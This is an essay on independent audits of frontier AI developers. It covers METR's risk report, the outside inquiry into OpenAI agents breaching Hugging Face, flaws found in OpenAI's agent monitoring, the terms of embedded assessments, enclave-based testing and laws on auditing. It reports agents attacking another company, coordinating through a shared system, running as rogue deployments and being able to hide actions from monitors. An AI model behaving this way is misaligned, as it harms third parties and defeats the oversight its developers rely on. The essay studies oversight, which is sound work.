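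Limited access probably mattered more than the approval. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving and that the company had shared those incidents. The next month, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach, during tests that OpenAI's monitors for misbehaving models did not cover. An auditor can't tell from a list of caught failures which activity is unmonitored. METR recognised a related limitation when it wrote that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to internal systems.

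#### The Frontier Risk Report

Four companies gave METR access to their best internal models for its report, and none had the right to approve the text. Each got a courtesy draft one week before the planned publication date. METR made small corrections in response and added some information.

METR wrote a private report for each company, then asked the company which facts METR could publish. A company could withdraw at any time before it approved any facts for publication. It could therefore read an unflattering report and leave without the public ever knowing that it had taken part. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether any others started and withdrew.

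METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Omitting those claims is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons leaves out which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards, which a customer or regulator would very much like to know.

#### The Hugging Face inquiry

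OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigators would examine, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. The scope covered what the agents did and why, but excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and earlier incidents during training. The investigators could therefore explain how agents came to attack another company, but not why staff had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Knowing why staff let it continue is at least as important for preventing another breach.

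The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions, except where the text mentions it.

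OpenAI also extended the inquiry beyond the two days on site originally planned. After the investigators noted gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of transcripts, which Wijk and colleagues believe made the report much stronger.

Six days is still very little time for this much material. The reviewers in Scale AI's study averaged 103 minutes per transcript. At that rate, three people would each need about 93 working days to read 1,300 transcripts, and these transcripts were extremely long. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

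Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after the next incident. They disclose that this influenced how they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator whose access was required by law would have less reason to worry about this.

#### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

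METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI that summer for a separate pilot. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several weaknesses in its system for monitoring agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

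OpenAI received 61 pages, while the published summary described the results only broadly, and the researchers couldn't reveal what OpenAI had redacted. They had deeper access to code than outside evaluators usually get, but less freedom to report than in the Hugging Face inquiry, which overlapped with this review. Deep access evidently doesn't guarantee a full public account, so a developer that advertises such access should also specify what the evaluators may publish.

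#### The November agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. They will do much of the work on OpenAI's premises.

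The most detailed public audit terms are those for Transluce's pilot with OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit, accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve each embedded Transluce staff member. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

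The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because outsiders have almost no other way to learn about these models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests failed to detect deception in an unreleased model, it could publish only its findings about released models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but outsiders would not know whether it had.

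Apollo has six people and will publish two reports. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors depends on an agreement about its scope.

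Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is closer to a contractor than an auditor, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Readers of Goodfire's findings should know this, whether it reassures them about the company's independence or worries them.

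### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. In response, Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same, giving evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Critics say the November agreements offer much less than that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve team members and choose which staff they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Tomek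 Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

The rule on conversations could prevent assessors from hearing about the problems they are there to find. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an employee who approaches them and isn't on the approved list. Suppose an engineer has seen agents using a shared system as a message board and her manager has told her to forget about it. She couldn't tell an assessor in confidence, even if he was in the same building. Because OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, many employees might not approach an assessor at all.

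OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to meet people who are not on the list, and there is a formal process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, argues that the company is giving them access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most to the safety claims being examined.

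The promise can also be read more narrowly. In October, METR wrote that independent evaluators would ideally have access comparable to "what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". On this reading, an assessor of alignment tests doesn't need the payroll system or the designs for a new phone, because an employee with the same job wouldn't have them either. But that employee would have Slack and could ask any colleague for help without going through a company contact.

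The November terms therefore don't meet Altman's pledge on either reading. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI could still meet the pledge later. It has discussed a longer assessment with Transluce for early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details.

thezvi finds that none of the four November assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI's September list of areas for outside review included checking whether a team had followed the conditions in its own safety case, a structured argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. An outside check of this kind in June might have revealed that the company was running cybersecurity tests without its monitors.

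### Reasons to limit what auditors see and publish

The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry embedded evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. An evaluator might work at three competing laboratories in one year and could pass on a good idea without meaning to. Rules against moving straight from one developer to another reduce the risk, but they shrink an already small pool of people who can do the work.

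Security is another reason to restrict auditors' access. Each extra person with access to a model's weights is someone a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. Requiring auditors to work on company devices that stay in the building is a sensible precaution, and it doesn't stop them from reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

Unreleased designs are harder to protect without affecting the findings, because an auditor who explains why a model is difficult to monitor may give away how it works. Publishing raw chains of thought can also help a competitor train a similar model. OpenAI's principles for assessors also give developers time to fix problems before publication. That period should have a fixed end, as in coordinated disclosure.

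None of these reasons justifies hiding that something is missing. Suppose auditors find a serious flaw in 20 of 100 audits, and the companies redact half of those flaws. The public then sees ten reports with a serious flaw and 90 that look clean. Ten of those 90 omit a serious flaw, and readers can't tell which. If auditors may state that a redaction affected their conclusions, readers can identify those ten and trust the other 80 more.

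Redaction statements of this kind have weaknesses. The auditor decides what counts as important, and may set a high threshold to stay on good terms with the company. Companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims from the Frontier Risk Report, and METR didn't mention these individually because it did not think the removals changed its conclusions. Readers also can't learn from a statement what the missing information was. They would know that something is wrong with, say, a developer's monitoring, but not whether to stop using its products.

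An unredacted copy should therefore go to somebody who can act on it. A board committee is better than nobody, but it shares some of the organisation's interests. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality would be more independent and could protect trade secrets just as well.

### Testing a model that the auditor can't see

Double-blind evaluation is a technical solution to some of the conflict between secrecy and checking. In an ordinary test, the auditor sends questions to the developer's servers, so the developer can see them and could train its next model to answer them. If the auditor instead runs the model on her own computers, the developer has to trust her with the weights. A double-blind evaluation hides the questions from the developer without requiring that trust. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, has carried one out on Google's Gemini.

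The general method usually relies on a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed certificate of exactly what it has loaded.
3. Each side checks the certificate. The developer then sends in the model and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted.
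4. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts them, puts the questions to the model and grades the answers.
5. Only the results that both sides agreed on in advance, such as an overall score, come out. The enclave then erases the rest.

The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights, and the developer never sees the questions. This removes the usual argument for letting a developer control a test, at least when a program can grade the answers.

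But a double-blind test can't do everything an audit should. A certificate can prove which file the enclave tested, but not that customers are using the same model with the same instructions and safeguards. Proving that would require a similar certificate from the servers that handle customers' requests. The auditor also can't read surprising answers and follow them up unless the agreed results include them, which matters because many serious discoveries begin with an odd answer. Both sides must also trust the maker of the hardware.

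The method also tests only the model. An enclave could have measured how well OpenAI's agents hacked software in July, but an auditor would have needed to see logs and talk to people to learn that the agents had internet access, that nobody had switched on the monitors or that staff had seen warnings in May.

### Whether audits come in time

A monitor looks for failures as they happen, while an audit can look for weaknesses that might cause failures later, so an audit can prevent harm even if it takes weeks. For example, the review of OpenAI's monitoring gave the company a chance to close a gap before agents used it to hide their actions.

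The developer can act on a private finding at once, while others have to wait until it is published. The public summary of that review came out on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. Another developer with a similar monitor could have had the same weakness throughout that time. The report on the Hugging Face breach appeared 46 days after the breach began. That is quick for an investigation of this size, but by then the report could only explain the attack and help prevent further attacks.

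Even an early warning may not help much if it is general. In May, METR concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, and expected these to become harder to stop in the coming months. About two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. These agents were working in tests that staff had started, so the attack didn't quite match METR's description, but it was close enough to make the warning look well judged. However, the warning didn't specify which system OpenAI should check, and it was based on evidence from February and March.

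If auditors come once a year, a weakness that appears at a random time goes unexamined for six months on average. Quarterly audits would reduce the average to about six weeks. Developers change their internal models much more often than that, so an audit can be out of date before its report is finished. The review of OpenAI's monitoring assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review.

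An assessor who stays inside the company could be faster. If one had been reading OpenAI's security alerts on 27 June, she could have asked that day why agents were using a shared system as a message board and whether the test should continue. She would have needed live access to the alerts and a quick way to reach someone who could stop the test. Transluce's agreement lets it take disagreements about access and redactions to executives and then to the board's committee, but a procedure designed for disputes isn't much use in an emergency outside working hours. An audit can check that a company has a good monitor for failures that do harm within hours, but it can't do the monitor's job.

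### What the law adds

All the audits described above happened because a company agreed to them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few qualified evaluators.

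Illinois has made outside audits a legal requirement with SB 315. Under such a requirement, a developer can't legally refuse an audit or end one that is going badly. This addresses the problem of developers quietly dropping audits and weakens their threat not to renew an auditor's contract. But developers can still choose the auditor, set the audit's scope and control edits to the report unless the law regulates those too. Congress could also override state audit requirements, as the original FRONTIER Act would.

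A law can protect auditors even when the companies they audit pay them, as American financial auditing shows. After Enron, Congress required an independent committee of the company's board to hire the auditor, made the partner in charge step down after five years and created a public body to inspect audit firms. An AI law could copy all three measures. Rotation would be the hardest to apply, because only a few organisations can currently audit a frontier developer.

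Two California bills from 2025 were meant to build up and supervise independent AI auditing organisations. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence if they were sued over harm from those models.

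The defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification without requiring it, but it would also have rewarded them for finding the most lenient certifier. If one body rejected 30% of models and another rejected 5%, developers would tend to choose the second, and the first might lower its standards to stay in business. The attorney general could prevent this only by checking the certifiers' work and withdrawing approval from careless ones, which requires some of the expertise that the state was relying on certifiers to provide.

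The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy the accord. Altman's pledge was more demanding, but it isn't legally binding either, and if it is broken, critics can do little except publicise that.

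### Investigating incidents as aviation does

A different model for the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American air accidents. Proposals for an AI incident board borrow several of its features.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate without being invited, and it can demand documents and testimony. It decides what to investigate, including the conduct of managers and regulators. Airlines and manufacturers help with the investigation because they understand their own aircraft, but their lawyers can't take part, and the NTSB controls what gets published. It can't fine anyone or order a repair. Federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide things from it.

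An AI board with similar powers could have begun its inquiry with the events of 26 May, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents on the internet. It could have interviewed the people who let the test continue in June, and compared OpenAI's logs with those of Hugging Face and the cloud company whose customer the agents had also reached. OpenAI could have asked the board to withhold trade secrets, but the board would have decided whether to do so.

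A board could also choose which incidents deserve an investigation. ITPro reports that, according to California's attorney general, the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. OpenAI invited outsiders to study that breach, which was already famous. A board with limited staff couldn't investigate all 80 incidents in depth, but it could pick the ones investigators would learn the most from, including near misses.

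Boards take a long time to finish investigations. The NTSB usually publishes basic facts within about a month, but its final reports often take one to two years, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model, the tests and the monitors. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations at any point in an investigation, and an AI board would probably have to rely on these much more than the NTSB does. It would also have to compete for investigators with developers, whose salaries a government agency would struggle to match.

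A crashed airliner is hard to overlook, so the NTSB rarely has to wait for the airline to report it. No law can give an AI board that advantage. The board would learn of many incidents only if the developer noticed and reported them, or if someone inside the company was willing to.
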